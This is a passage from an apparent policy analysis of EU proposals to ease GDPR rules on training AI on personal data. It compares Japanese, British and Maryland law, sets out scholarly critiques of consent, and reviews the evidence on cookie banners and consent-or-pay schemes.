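The exception would not help chatbot providers with what users type, because the June recitals exclude sensitive data that an AI system acquires or receives while in use. It would not help OpenAI, for example, when the woman in Lyon tells ChatGPT about her friend Karim's multiple sclerosis.

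Another change could take some training data out of the GDPR. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the member states refused. Instead they wrote a separate article on pseudonymisation, under which coded data do not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. If a hospital sold coded scans to a developer that could not identify the patients, the developer would need no legal ground to use them, whereas Article 88bis would at least require a balancing test. If the developer passed the scans to someone who could identify the patients, the GDPR would apply again. The idea follows the CJEU's 2025 ruling on coded records, so it is partly law already. The Council wants the EDPB to explain how companies should apply it.

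### The Parliament's position

In March, the European Council, made up of the heads of state and government, called for agreement on the package before the end of 2026. That will not happen, because negotiations can begin only when the Parliament has a position, which Rudl and others expect in February 2027.

Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees produced a joint draft in June that largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Other members then tabled more than 1,500 amendments. Ströbele Romero describes the two lead negotiators as holding opposite views. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Social Democrat, cannot imagine Europe becoming more competitive by hollowing out data protection. Aura Salla of the centre-right European People's Party wants real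 deregulation and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows the use of data.

Salla would also like to bring European data into trade talks with the United States, so that American companies at least pay for it. This is hard to reconcile with the Council's text, since a company that relies on legitimate interest pays nothing. In proposing it, she also concedes part of noyb's argument that the permission would mainly benefit large American companies.

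### What the GDPR has cost companies so far

The economic case relies on studies of the GDPR's effects since 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and found that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the regulation took effect. From a model of the market with and without the GDPR, it estimated that in the long run the regulation reduced both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third.

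Removing abandoned apps that hardly anyone opened does consumers little harm. The larger estimate of harm depends on the apps that developers never launched. Developers cannot predict which apps will succeed, so when they launch half as many, the public also loses some that would have become popular. The argument is reasonable, but it relies heavily on timing to link these losses to the GDPR. The Play Store sells worldwide, so it is hard to find similar apps that the GDPR did not affect, and Google was also tightening its own technical requirements for apps in 2018, when the GDPR took effect.

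Draghi's 20% comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), which has a better comparison group. It uses seven years of records from a large global cloud-computing provider to compare changes at European firms with changes at similar American firms. In response to the GDPR, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing. The researchers calculated from these figures that the regulation had acted like a 20% rise in the cost of data.

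The 26% drop in stored data is solid evidence that the GDPR changed how firms behave. It is less clear whether the drop measures harm, because data minimisation is supposed to make firms store less. Some of the lost data may be records that firms never needed, and the study does not measure what people gained when firms stopped keeping them.

Investment also seems to have suffered, at least at first. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), Jia, Jin and Wagman found that European technology startups had fewer funding rounds and raised less money than American ones after the GDPR took effect.

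Another early effect favoured the largest companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors in the week after the GDPR took effect, and that the suppliers' market became 17% more concentrated. noyb warns that a wide permission for AI would entrench the biggest platforms, but these results suggest that strict rules can also do so.

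None of these studies examined a company training a generative model. They measured the effects of the GDPR as a whole, including its paperwork, fines and consent rules. Article 88bis would clarify one legal ground and leave nearly all the other duties in place, so an app developer who gave up in 2018 because of compliance costs would face the same costs under the new text. The studies also cannot separate the effect of privacy law from other reasons the United States leads in AI, such as cheaper capital. Mistral has built competitive models under the existing GDPR.

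The nearest evidence on AI comes from Italy, where ChatGPT was unavailable for about four weeks in spring 2023 after the data protection authority intervened. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, tracked the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools for bypassing blocks. Losing access to an AI product can therefore reduce output, though here it did so only briefly. The study concerns access to a chatbot and provides no evidence about how much personal data a developer needs to train one.

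In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (September 2026), Berjon, a digital policy expert, disputes the premise that weaker rules help business. He argues that companies and customers invest in markets with dependable rules, and that most of the Omnibus's data provisions would work against the Commission's own aims. His argument is about trust and does not include an estimate. An impact assessment could have tested both sides' claims.

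### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan is considering a permission that depends on what the developer produces. Its privacy law already lets companies use ordinary personal data for a stated purpose without consent, but generally requires consent before they pass data to another company or collect sensitive data such as medical histories. In January 2026 Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission set out a plan to drop these consent requirements when the data are used only to produce statistics, including AI development that is equivalent to producing statistics. For sensitive data, the change would cover data that are already public.

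Under the Japanese plan, a company that supplies data and the developer that receives them would have to publish certain details and make a written agreement, and the developer could not use the data for anything else or pass them on. The plan would also introduce financial penalties for serious violations. Under these rules, a hospital could supply records to a model developer without asking its patients, which goes further than the EU's exception for leftover sensitive data. But the ban on other uses is a clearer limit than anything in Article 88bis.

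The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU and has since amended them. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, creates a list of "recognised legitimate interests" that need no balancing test. The list includes preventing crime, responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people. Parliament did not include AI training, although ministers can extend the list within limits. The Act also confirms that commercial research can count as scientific research, and lets people consent to a broad area of research before its exact purposes are known. Both changes may help some AI developers, but a company that scrapes the web for a commercial chatbot must still pass the balancing test.

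In December 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, concluded that legitimate interest was the only available legal ground for training generative models on scraped personal data, and that developers still had to meet all of that ground's conditions.

Meta's pause was shorter in Britain than the eleven months it lasted in the EU. Meta suspended its British training plans in June 2024 too, but after talks with the Information Commissioner's Office it announced in September that it would go ahead. It made the corresponding announcement for the EU seven months later. The relevant British rules were then still almost identical to the EU's, so their wording can hardly explain the difference. Britain has a single regulator, whereas the Irish authority had to consult regulators in the rest of Europe. If that consultation caused the extra delay, Article 88bis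 would not have prevented it.

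## The case for fixed limits in place of consent

Some scholars think that opt-in and opt-out both place too much of a burden on individuals. They argue that people cannot judge what companies will do with their data, and that one person's choice can affect others who had no say. They therefore want the law to restrict what companies do with personal data, whatever people have agreed to. Most would keep consent but give it much less weight. The US state of Maryland has put part of this idea into law.

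### Solove's critique of privacy self-management

The law professor Daniel Solove uses the term "privacy self-management" for laws that give people rights over their data and leave them to weigh the costs and benefits. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he argued that this cannot work even for careful people, because too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with each of them. Much of the harm also arises when organisations combine data gathered over years, so no single decision looks dangerous when a person makes it.

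In a later article Solove describes an online shop that offers a 10% discount to customers who let it track them. The discount is immediate, and a customer who isn't buying anything embarrassing will probably accept. She cannot know what she will look at next year or what an algorithm will infer from it, partly because the inference also depends on other customers' data. Solove has studied privacy for more than 25 years and says he cannot confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. He would have to question the company's engineers and read its contracts, then do the same for thousands of other companies.

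If Solove is right, no wording could make a request to train AI on people's posts specific and clear enough. This is a serious problem for campaigners who want companies to ask first.

### Murky consent

Solove does not want governments to decide every use of data instead. Some people like trading their data for discounts, and he thinks the law should respect that. The compromise he proposes is to keep consent but weaken it. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, would treat most agreements about data as doubtful, and so as giving the company only a limited licence that a regulator could cancel. The company would have four duties:

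- It must ask in a way that suits the risk. A notice might be enough for a minor use, while a dangerous one would need an opt-in or a warning that slows people down.
- It may not use data in ways that people would not reasonably expect.
- It must put people's interests before its own.
- It may not expose them or society to unreasonable risk.

If a company adds a line about AI training to its privacy notice, Solove expects many people to accept it, whether the company uses opt-in or opt-out. Under his second duty, their acceptance would not count if they could not reasonably have expected the training. He would, in effect, apply something like the GDPR's balancing test for legitimate interest to consent as well.

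Solove also thinks opt-in can make matters worse, because a recorded click gives the company confidence to do more with the data. He would rather keep companies permanently unsure of their legal position, whereas the European Commission wants to remove legal uncertainty for AI developers. His approach may well make companies careful, but it would be hardest on small ones that cannot afford lawyers to assess the risk.

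### Scraping as a privilege

Solove's *Murky Consent* mainly concerns companies that deal directly with people. Scrapers don't deal with people directly, and Solove and Hartzog (2025) argue in *The Great Scrape* that scraping personal data violates nearly every principle of privacy law. If someone deletes a post, for example, the platform can remove it, but scrapers that person has never heard of keep their copies. A business that buys data from a platform normally has to sign a contract protecting the platform's users, while a scraper takes the same data without one.

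Scrapers usually reply that the data were already public. Solove and Hartzog answer with a 1989 US Supreme Court case in which reporters asked for the FBI's compiled criminal records on individuals. Much of the information was available in courthouses and police stations around the country, but the Court still found a privacy interest in the compilation because it saw a vast difference between scattered files and one computerised summary. A training set is also a compilation, though developers normally use it to learn patterns in language rather than to look people up.

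The two scholars nevertheless oppose a ban on scraping, because search engines, journalists and researchers depend on it and a ban would favour large platforms that already hold enormous collections of data. They also reject consent, because platforms would get users to click "accept" and then sell access to their posts. Reddit began charging for automated access in 2023.

One proposal would let companies scrape personal data only if they first show that doing so serves the public interest. The benefit to society would have to be specific, outweigh the risks, and at least match what the scraper gains. Companies could make a profit, but convenience, such as a more efficient workplace, would not be enough to justify scraping. The public, including disadvantaged groups, should have a real say in the decision. Some uses, such as scraping faces to identify people, might be banned outright. Websites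 would have to protect their users from scrapers as part of their duty to keep data secure.

A general-purpose chatbot is a hard case for this test because it can explain multiple sclerosis to a worried friend and write advertising emails for a shop, and the developer scrapes the same pages for both. Solove and Hartzog admit that their framework will be difficult to build, and they leave it to legislators to decide which uses qualify. The EU member states' draft of June 2026 also mentions benefits to society, but only as something the company should consider when it assesses its own interest.

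### When one person's data affect another

Solove's main objection to consent is that people cannot choose well for themselves. Viljoen (2021) argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that even a perfect choice would not account for the other people it affects.

She imagines a company that sells police software for recognising gang tattoos. Adam, a former gang member who regrets his past, uploads pictures of his tattoos to a website for enthusiasts. He labels them as gang tattoos because he hopes this will help identify other members. The company buys the website and trains its software on the pictures, and the police use it to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam shared his data willingly and the company used them as he wished, so stronger consent rights for Adam would not have protected Ben.

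Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical, and the relation between Adam and Ben horizontal. Privacy law deals mostly with vertical relations. But companies collect data largely to learn about groups, and then apply what they learn to anyone with the same characteristics. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, for instance, collected data directly from about 270,000 people who downloaded an app. It obtained the profiles of about 87 million Facebook users through these people's social networks, and used the profiles to train a program that targeted political advertisements.

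One person's consent to AI training can also affect people who refuse. noyb suggests that Meta could train on the posts of the 10% of users who might agree. A model could learn from those users how people with depression tend to write, and an employer could then use it to look for signs of depression in messages from someone who refused.

The GDPR gives that person some protection. Analysing her messages is processing her data, so the employer would need a legal ground and an exception for health data. Viljoen's criticism, which is about American law, therefore applies with less force in Europe. But the GDPR gives the woman no say over the training, which uses none of her data.

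Viljoen's second example shows that refusing consent can also harm others. A private company and a public water authority in a drought-prone area both record each household's water use. The company wants to sell what it learns to advertisers and insurers, while the authority wants to share out water fairly. A law based only on consent treats the two alike. A resident who refuses gains little, because the authority can estimate her use from similar households. If many people refuse, however, the authority's plans become less accurate, and the poorest districts, which face the worst shortages, suffer most.

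She concludes that communities should decide through democratic institutions which data to collect and why. This is more convincing for data about a town's water than for data from the web, because the town has a council that could decide, whereas an AI developer trains on the writing of people in many countries who share no electorate.

### Bargaining together and regulating the supply chain

King and Meinhardt (2024), in the Stanford University white paper *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, agree that AI's demand for data harms society in ways that individual rights cannot fix. They would still keep consent, and their first recommendation is to replace opt-out with opt-in. Their other two recommendations would supplement that change.

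One proposal is to regulate the whole supply chain of AI data. A forum post may pass from the website to a scraper, then to a company that compiles datasets, a model developer and the businesses that use the model. King and Meinhardt want transparency and accountability for datasets at every stage. Such a rule would cover the data brokers that the EDPB left out of its scraping guidelines. King and Saade, in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, go further, suggesting that policymakers consider rules to keep personal data out of the training pipeline and to restrict what models can output.

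The other recommendation is to support data intermediaries, organisations that would help people exercise their rights, and software that would apply people's preferences automatically. An intermediary with enough members could bargain with a developer much as a trade union does with an employer. One Facebook user has nothing to bargain with, but an organisation acting for a million of them might obtain payment, a deletion deadline or a ban on certain uses.

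Solove doubts that software can make these decisions well, because whether to share data depends on the circumstances. An earlier attempt, the "Do Not Track" setting in web browsers, failed. Bargaining also doesn't solve Viljoen's problem. Adam's union might win him a good price for his pictures, but Ben does not belong to it, and paying Adam does not get Ben released.

### Zarsky's argument that the limits cannot work

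The law professor Tal Zarsky criticised the GDPR from the opposite direction. He argued in *Incompatible* (2017) that its rules on purpose limitation, data minimisation, special category data and automated decisions cannot be reconciled with big data analysis, which searches large collections for patterns. Analysts who do not know which patterns they will find cannot state a precise purpose beforehand or know which records they will not need. If a hospital deletes old patients' addresses because it no longer needs them for treatment, nobody can use its records to discover that an illness was common near a particular factory.

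One reply is that the GDPR is more flexible than this. Its exception for research and statistics would let the hospital keep addresses for a properly protected study. A year before Zarsky, *Regime Change?* (Mayer-Schönberger and Padova, 2016) reached a more mixed verdict. It found that the GDPR tightened the rules on collecting data but was less clear-cut on purpose limitation and on how long organisations may keep data.

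The exception for statistics only partly helps AI developers. According to the GDPR's preamble, statistical results must not be used to support decisions about a particular person, but a company that screens job applicants with AI wants to use them for that purpose.

Another reply is to accept the conflict and ask which side should give way. Solove and Hartzog, like Zarsky, find that current practice and privacy principles are incompatible, but they want scrapers to change as well as the law. Zarsky's argument shows that the limits have drawbacks, but we can't tell from the conflict alone whether those drawbacks outweigh what the limits protect.

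Zarsky's worry has also proved less serious in practice, but only because developers can declare very broad purposes, which should not reassure supporters of data minimisation. Maryland's legislators prevented such broad declarations by not letting companies choose the purpose.

### Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act

Under the Maryland Act, a business may collect only the personal data that are "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide or maintain a product or service the person has requested. For sensitive data, such as health information, the standard rises to "strictly necessary" and covers all processing as well as collection. Businesses may not sell sensitive data at all.

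Consent does not lift either limit on sensitive data. Other states let businesses collect such data if the consumer agrees, according to *Now in Effect*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* adds that a company cannot make unnecessary collection lawful by updating its privacy notice, and may have to change its business. For most other purposes, the Act still relies on individual choice. People who do not want businesses to sell their ordinary data or use it for targeted advertising must opt out, although a browser signal can do this for them.

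Other American laws have weaker versions of the same limits. California requires collection to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose, and Virginia requires a business to get consent before using data for a purpose inconsistent with the one it disclosed. Both laws start from the company's purpose, as the GDPR does. Some older federal laws set firmer limits for particular industries. Video rental companies, for example, must destroy customers' records within a year after they stop needing them.

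Maryland's Act took effect on 1 October 2025 but does not apply to processing before 1 April 2026 (Burstein and Del Priore, 2025, *Three Compliance Curve Balls to Watch Under Maryland's Comprehensive Privacy Law (MODPA)*). Until April 2027, the state's attorney general must consider giving a company 60 days to correct an alleged violation. After that period, a company faces penalties of up to $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 for later ones, according to the law firm Potomac Law.

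The legislature has already strengthened the Act. Usercentrics, which sells consent software, reports that a 2026 amendment extended the definition of sensitive data to include data that companies infer. This matters for AI because a company may infer an illness from someone's shopping without asking about her health. The amendment also restricted sales of personal data to government bodies that have recently taken part in immigration enforcement.

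### How the Act differs from the GDPR

The Maryland limit most resembles the GDPR's contract ground, as the CJEU interpreted it in the French railway case. Maryland applies a slightly looser version of that test to nearly all collection. It has no equivalent of legitimate interest, so a business cannot justify collecting extra data by showing that its own interest outweighs the customer's.

Under Article 9 of the GDPR, a person's explicit consent lifts the ban on processing special category data, unless EU or member state law provides that it cannot. Maryland does not let anyone waive its limits on processing sensitive data by consenting.

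The Act is narrower than the GDPR in other respects. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland* explains that the Act does not apply to federal, state or local government, whereas the GDPR covers most public bodies. Like many state privacy laws, it also exempts publicly available information, which the GDPR does not.

### Who decides what is necessary

The business decides first, and the attorney general can challenge its decision. The privacy lawyer Duane Pozza calls the Act's standard stricter than those of other states but "relatively" undefined, according to Privacy Daily's *Businesses Must Soon Comply With Novel Md. Data Minimization Law* (2025). Bloomberg Government expects the attorney general's cases to clarify the standard.

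Disputes are likely to be over what the customer requested. A food delivery app clearly needs an address, but the company may also say that it offers personalised recommendations, which need a history of every meal the customer has ordered. If a company can justify collecting more data by describing its service more broadly, the limit gives little more protection than one tied to the company's own purpose. The CJEU addressed this problem by ruling that data is not necessary just because the contract mentions it. Maryland's courts would need to be equally firm, and Solove warns that regulators must not defer to companies on what is reasonable.

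### Whether fixed limits are paternalistic

Fixed limits prevent some people from doing what they want with their own data. In Maryland, a person cannot agree to let a sleep-tracking app sell her records in exchange for a free subscription, even if she wants to. Solove objects to making this kind of rule general, because people often choose badly and a government that overrode every doubtful choice would leave them little freedom.

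He does accept limits on unreasonable risks, which he compares to product safety law. Shoppers may buy unhealthy food but not contaminated food, and drivers choose among cars that must all meet minimum standards. The analogy fits some data practices better than others. Contaminated food harms nearly everyone who eats it, whereas selling sleep records harms some people badly and others not at all.

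Viljoen's argument is a better defence against the charge of paternalism. A rule is paternalistic if it protects people from their own choices, but a rule against using Adam's pictures to train the tattoo software would protect Ben. Legislators who ban a use of data because it harms third parties have to show that the harm is real, but they do not have to claim to know Adam's interests better than he does.

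### Whether the Maryland limit would allow general-purpose training

The Act's effect on AI training depends on where the data come from. A chatbot provider has to collect a user's question in order to answer it, so collecting it meets the limit on ordinary data. That limit applies to collection and does not clearly stop the provider from training on the question afterwards.

The stricter limit covers any processing of health questions, including training. A provider would have to argue that training on them is strictly necessary to provide or maintain the chatbot, which is hard when OpenAI and others sell business versions that don't train on customers' chats by default. An opt-in would not help the provider, because the limit applies even with consent. On this point Maryland's law protects users more than the GDPR does.

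The wording works badly when users mention other people. The friend in Lyon requested a service from ChatGPT, but Karim, whose diagnosis she described, did not. If a similar conversation took place in Maryland, a literal reading might forbid the provider from processing the diagnosis, even to answer her. The legislators almost certainly did not intend that. They seem to have been thinking of a shop handling its own customers' data.

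Scraping raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. People whose web pages a developer copies have not requested a service from it, so none of their data can be necessary to provide one. Applied strictly, the limit would end the training of general-purpose models on scraped personal data. The Act avoids this result by exempting publicly available information, which includes much of the scraped data.

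Neither result suits Solove and Hartzog, who consider a total ban untenable and want privacy law to protect public data. A limit tied to a requested service can restrict the data companies collect from their customers. For people who requested no service, legislators would need another test, such as the public interest or the GDPR's balancing test.

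## Whether consent gives people control

Supporters of opt-in consent want companies to ask people before training AI on their data, while Solove doubts that people's answers would mean much. AI companies have rarely asked, so the best evidence comes from cookie banners. Websites need consent as the GDPR defines it for most cookies, which makes banners the largest trial of that definition so far.

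### How long informed consent would take

Consent must be informed, and websites mostly inform people through privacy policies. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long Americans would need to read the policy of every website they visited, once a year each. They used the policies of the 75 most popular sites and a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which gave about ten minutes per policy. According to the ABA Journal's *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*, they estimated that the average American visited 1,462 sites a year. Reading all the policies would therefore take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. Even Cranor, who studies privacy policies professionally, says she does not spend that long on them (Tkacik, 2017, *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*).

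The estimate describes an ideal reader, and someone who opens a page for ten seconds has little reason to read its policy. But it counts only the websites themselves, and many sites also pass data to advertising companies. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined the consent banners of 680 popular British websites in September 2019. Banners that listed the companies that would receive data named a median of 315. The descriptions of these companies averaged 7,985 words per site, about half an hour's reading.

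### How the design of a banner changes the answer

Between November 2018 and March 2019, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, showed each of 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website one of several consent banners and recorded their clicks. A notice in the bottom left corner got a response from 37.1% of visitors, compared with 2.9% for a bar across the top. A link to the privacy policy made no significant difference.

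The choices on offer mattered more, even between two versions of the notice that didn't push people towards accepting. When the notice had two equally prominent buttons, more visitors accepted cookies than declined them. When it listed purposes such as analytics and marketing next to empty boxes, almost nobody allowed them all.

Nouwens and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 40 people in the United States, where European banners would not interfere. A browser extension added consent notices to websites during their normal browsing. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing purposes or companies on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy regulation, puts the effect of removing the refusal button at 20 to 30 points across studies.

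The participants rarely looked past the first page, and only 17 of their 1,280 answers selected particular purposes or companies. When the researchers later showed them a chart of their choices, eleven disagreed at least somewhat that these matched their ideal settings. People who were not fully satisfied most often blamed the interface, though some feared that a website would stop working if they refused. Most participants were young and university-educated, and the researchers had recruited them largely through a computer science mailing list, so other people would probably cope less well.

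Utz and colleagues found the same fear in Germany. Of 94 visitors who said what they expected to happen if they declined cookies, 28 thought they would lose access to the site. Another 12 thought the site would behave as if they had accepted. Of 61 who had clicked on the notice, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them and only 11 to protect their privacy. These were volunteers from a much larger group of visitors, so the proportions are rough.

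People also seem to overestimate how carefully they choose. *Senseful Consense* (2026), a paper on simpler banners, cites a 2024 survey by the German company Bitkom Research in which 33% of about 1,000 internet users said they customised their cookie choices. It also cites recorded behaviour, in which 68% of visitors ignored or closed the banner, 25.4% accepted everything, 5.3% rejected everything and 0.4% opened the detailed settings. The two groups were different, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

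### Defaults and AI training

The strongest effect in the German experiment came from ticking the boxes in advance. Visitors who clicked "Submit" without changing anything refused cookies if the boxes were empty and accepted them if the boxes were ticked. Cookiebot, a company that supplies banners, gave the researchers records from about 2,000 other websites for comparison. The table shows the share who accepted, among visitors who either accepted or declined all cookies.

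| Data | Boxes empty | Boxes already ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping site (Utz and colleagues) | 0.16% of 1,239 | 83.55% of 1,380 |
| Cookiebot's customers | 5.59% of 1.1 million | 98.84% of 2.0 million |

Most people in both sets left the boxes as they found them, so a company that sets the default largely decides the result, whatever its users think. The columns don't reliably show what people want, because the people who did change the boxes behaved differently in the two sets. On the German site, one visitor in six unticked every box and hardly anyone ticked them all, which suggests that people with a firm view mostly refuse. In Cookiebot's records, more people overrode a refusal than overrode an acceptance, which suggests the opposite.

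The ban on pre-ticked boxes applies only to consent, so it does not stop chatbot providers that rely on legitimate interest from training on user data by default. Judging by the cookie experiments, many of the Claude users who left Anthropic's training setting on in 2025 would have left it off if it had been off by default.

No large AI company seems to have published how many users opt out, so the size of the effect for AI training is unknown. The nearest evidence is a 2025 Gallup Institute survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, of whom only 7% wanted Meta to use their data to train AI. However, noyb commissioned the survey during its dispute with Meta, and people may answer differently in an app they use every day, where Meta would explain the benefits and its designers know how to encourage people to agree.

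Still, the survey makes it hard to believe that people who did not object to Meta's training were content with it. Unless the great majority of users filled in the objection form, which nothing suggests, Meta trained on the posts of many people who would have refused if asked. The figure is also close to the 10% that noyb assumed when it argued that Meta could manage with volunteers. But the default would also partly explain a small number of volunteers under opt-in, so noyb could not treat everyone who ignored the request as an opponent of AI.

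### Consent or pay

A person may understand a consent request and still have little choice. In July 2023 the CJEU held that Facebook's users must be free to refuse data processing that the service does not need, and that Meta must offer those who refuse an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta relied on this wording that November, when it began charging European users who refused personalised advertising €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on a phone.

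Nearly everyone accepts tracking when refusing it means paying prices like these. In its complaint against Meta, noyb cited the head of a company that runs such payment schemes for publishers, who had said that 99.9% of visitors agree to tracking when the alternative costs €1.99. noyb contrasted this with surveys in which 3% to 10% of people wanted personalised advertising. The figures come from different sources, but the difference is so large that the fee must explain most of it. Publishers reply that they have to earn money somehow, and that a newspaper has no duty to give away its articles.

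In an April 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that large online platforms in most cases cannot obtain valid consent if they offer users only a choice between accepting behavioural advertising and paying a fee. The Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg data protection authorities had requested the opinion. The EDPB said platforms should consider also offering a free version with advertising that uses less personal data or none. The opinion covers only large platforms and leaves open whether the same conclusion applies to smaller publishers.

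The Commission reached a similar result under the Digital Markets Act's rule against combining data without consent. On 23 April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million for not letting users choose a version of its services that used less of their data but was otherwise equivalent. The decision covered March to November 2024, when the Act already applied and Meta offered only the two choices. That November, Meta lowered its prices and added a free version whose advertisements were less personalised.

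In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta had agreed to change the options it offers users again. From January 2026, its European users could choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertising and sharing less data for more limited personalisation. The Commission welcomed the change but did not declare the new design lawful, and it planned to collect evidence on how people used it. Meta still offers the subscription, so the dispute has shifted from whether it may charge to how good the free alternative must be.

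An AI company could easily make the same offer, with a free chatbot that trains on conversations and a paid one that does not. The EDPB's reasoning would apply if the company relied on consent, but a company that relied on legitimate interest would be in a different position, because users can object without paying.

### Is consent at fault, or the failure to punish bad banners?

There are two explanations for these results. One is that consent cannot work when people face so many requests and know so little about them. The other is that most of the banners are illegal and regulators have not stopped websites from using them.

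Considerable evidence supports the second explanation. In 2019 only 11.8% of the British banners met three minimum conditions: an explicit act of consent, refusal as easy as acceptance, and no pre-ticked boxes. Half had no "reject all" button. Five years later, *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) checked 254,148 websites in 31 countries and found that 15% of those with banners were minimally compliant. The tests differed, so the three-point difference is not evidence of progress. When people cannot easily refuse, their choices do not show that they are unable to decide.

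Refusing cookies often fails to stop data collection, even on sites with a refusal button. In *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024) built a program that clicked through the banners of 97,000 websites popular in the EU and recorded which cookies the sites then set. Of the sites that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably kept collecting their data after they did. The more popular sites were more likely to offer a refusal button, but also more likely to ignore refusals. A regulator that checked only the banners would not detect this continued collection.

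Enforcement seems to change what websites display. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used web archives to follow 11,364 sites in 30 countries. Among those that had a banner throughout, the share offering a way to refuse rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024. In France, the number of sites with a refusal button jumped in the months after December 2021, when the CNIL penalised Google and Meta for not putting one beside their "accept" buttons. The CNIL's earlier written recommendation had produced no such jump. Complaints also helped, as 42% of the 500 websites that noyb complained about in May 2021, all using the same banner supplier, had corrected their banners by August.

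The 2025 audit, by contrast, found little evidence that fines or guidance had affected compliance. The choice of banner supplier explained 18% of the differences between sites. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because the audit compared countries at one moment, which can hide change over time within a country. It also used a stricter test than the history, which counted a refusal option on any page of the banner. The French case persuades me more than the comparison of countries, where the history found only a moderate correlation between the number of cases and compliance. Denmark had the best banners in 2024 but no recorded fines. Someone who works for the CNIL co-wrote the history, although its figures on banners come from an automated program.

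*ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) supports the French result over a shorter period. It followed 2,400 websites for nine months. After enforcement actions, the share with a "reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points, and the share with pre-ticked boxes fell by 4.8 points.

Other findings would hold even if the GDPR were perfectly enforced. Reading privacy policies would still take an estimated 244 hours a year. In the German experiment, most people who answered a notice with two buttons of equal size accepted, while almost all of those who answered one with unticked boxes refused. A strict lawyer might object, as the researchers did, that the two-button notice bundles several purposes together. But if the law ruled out that notice, its choice of design would decide the outcome. People who were shown every option also almost never made the specific choices that the GDPR expects.

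Each explanation is partly right. Enforcement can make refusal effective, which matters a great deal to people who want to refuse, but it cannot ensure that those who click to agree have made an informed decision. For AI training, this supports the campaigners' point that opt-in protects people who ignore the request, but the agreement of the rest does not prove that they understood what they agreed to.

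### One signal for every website

If the problem is that websites ask for consent too often, people could answer once for all of them. The Commission proposed this in November 2025 as Article 88b of the Digital Omnibus. People would record their choices in their browser, operating system or a special program, which would send them to each website in machine-readable form, and websites would have to follow them. The large browser makers would have had four years to build in the function, according to Cornelißen, and a site that received a refusal could not have asked again for six months. News media would have been exempt because the Commission did not want to endanger their advertising income.

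More than 15 years ago, some browsers introduced "Do Not Track", a signal telling websites not to follow the user. It failed because the advertising industry ignored it. Germany later created a legal framework for consent software but let websites ignore the software's signals. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, reports that the German regulator had certified only one provider by June 2026.

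Google used this history against the proposal. Its submission, quoted in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* (Heer, 2026), asked the Commission to delete Article 88b and called the idea a "proven-failed architecture". The comparison is weak, since "Do Not Track" was voluntary and Article 88b would have been binding. noyb's *Open Letter*, published in September 2026 with 18 other organisations, businesses and academics, pointed out that California and many other US states already require websites to respect such signals. Browser signals are still far from common, according to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026). Many websites also send data to advertising companies with a note that the visitor has refused consent, and rely on the recipients to discard it. Regulators would need to check that websites comply with a binding signal, just as they do with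 banners.

The signal would work better for refusing than for agreeing. Someone can sensibly refuse all tracking without knowing the details, but consent must be specific, so a general yes to every website would hardly qualify. Perhaps for this reason, according to Dachwitz, the Commission wanted software to manage the choice for each website and did not plan a single refusal of all tracking. The browser's default setting would also matter a great deal. If the ticked boxes are any guide, most people would keep whatever the browser maker had set, and Google, which makes the most popular browser, earns much of its money from advertising.

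The member states never reached these details. Germany, France and other governments opposed the article, warning that it would harm European business, and a draft in June 2026 removed it. In its position of 21 October, the Council confirmed the removal and kept the cookie rule in the ePrivacy Directive.

The Council instead wants websites to ask for consent less often. They would not need it for cookies that provide a service the user has requested, keep that service or the user's device secure, measure a site's own audience anonymously, or measure advertisements that depend only on the page being viewed. Tracking people across websites would still require consent. Visitors could refuse with one click, and a site could not ask again for at least four months. According to Rudl, Germany thought three months was enough and wanted exceptions that would let sites ask sooner.

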